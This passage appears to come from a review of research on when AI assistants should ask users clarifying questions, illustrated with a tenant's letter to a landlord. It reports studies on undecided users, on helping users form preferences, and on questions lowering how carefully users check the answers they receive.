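Giving a model more time to think may not make it ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above the low setting. They suggest that models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

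Value-of-information methods can also stop asking too early if they consider only one question at a time. Suppose the assistant must either rewrite the letter or correct only the spelling, and a rewrite is right only if the lease is ending and the tenant wants to stay. If each has an even chance of being true, a rewrite is right a quarter of the time. Learning that the lease is ending raises this to a half, but with the figures above, correcting only the spelling is still better. Asking only about the lease therefore looks worthless, although asking both questions would tell the assistant exactly what to do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness.

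### Users who have not decided

All of this assumes that the user has an intention for the assistant to discover. The undecided users whom Jo and colleagues describe don't have one yet. If the assistant gives them a finished letter, they may like it at first and regret it later, or may find it hard to imagine alternatives.

A clarifying question can cause the same problem. If an assistant asks whether the letter should be firm or friendly, the tenant may pick one without considering whether to ask for a rent reduction or phone instead of writing. The formula would count this as a success because the tenant gave a clear answer and the assistant followed it. It doesn't distinguish between intentions the user already had and those the question created.

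Jo and colleagues propose a similar trade-off with a broader idea of harm. The assistant should minimise

expected harm of a wrong response + λ × cost of learning more

where λ is how much weight the developer gives to the user's time and patience. Harm includes later effects, such as settling too soon on the first idea. They would have the assistant judge how far the user has got, help them explore if they are still undecided, and do more of the work itself as the plan becomes definite. They admit that this kind of harm is hard to measure and that users who want a quick answer may find the extra steps paternalistic.

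Their evidence that current methods fail is limited. They tried two assistants trained to collaborate or ask questions on a few realistic scenarios. One often produced finished work too early, and the other asked generic questions that delayed its help. These examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is or whether users ended up worse off.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers, distinguishes between preferences that people haven't fully formed, details they have left open, and intentions they have settled but failed to communicate. A direct question suits the last of these. A tenant who doesn't mind whether the date goes at the top or the bottom of a letter to the landlord would probably prefer the assistant to choose, but one who doesn't know whether to threaten the landlord needs help thinking about it.

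### Do questions help people decide?

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Nobody could answer every question outright. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking to see examples, and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation.

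This suggests an assistant can help an undecided user by showing them examples. A tenant who can't say how firm the letter should be may find it easier to choose between two versions of the second paragraph. But Saracay and colleagues counted any stated preference as a success. Some people may have named whatever they had just seen, and the study didn't check whether they still wanted it later.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five models with simulated shoppers who needed this kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but shoppers ended up with the right item only 28 percent of the time when it had to help them form those preferences in conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they rarely explained a technical feature. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers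 to confirm something they had already said.

Asking is less useful when some users can't answer. In the version of the landlord example without an offer or a note, asking was best when p was between 0.2 and 0.5. If a quarter of users can't say what they want, and the assistant then has to make its best guess, that range shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.33.

An assistant that helps users form a preference can also influence it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes an assistant trained to suggest possibilities until users discover what they want. The paper assumes that users already lean towards some of these possibilities, but acknowledges that a user with no initial direction may base their intentions entirely on the assistant's suggestions.

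A more specific goal isn't necessarily a better one. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot wrote much more specific ones than people who used a questionnaire, but how specific their goals were did not reliably predict their progress once the analysis accounted for other factors.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that questions can make people less careful. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task came with three firm requirements. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then followed their replies in its answer. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who needed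 a lock within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reading the answer | 81 | 55 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the mistake | 38% | 30% (no clear difference) |

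People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. Part of the rise in acceptance is reasonable, because the assistant's answers fitted their preferences. The experiment can't separate the effect of this better fit from the effect of the questions themselves, since the assistant always used what people told it. But a better fit didn't make the late delivery acceptable, and people spent less time checking for such problems.

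People most often missed mistakes in the parts of the answer that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of answers with a mistake there, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere. A tenant who has just told the assistant to keep the second paragraph firm may be less likely to notice if it changes a repair date there.
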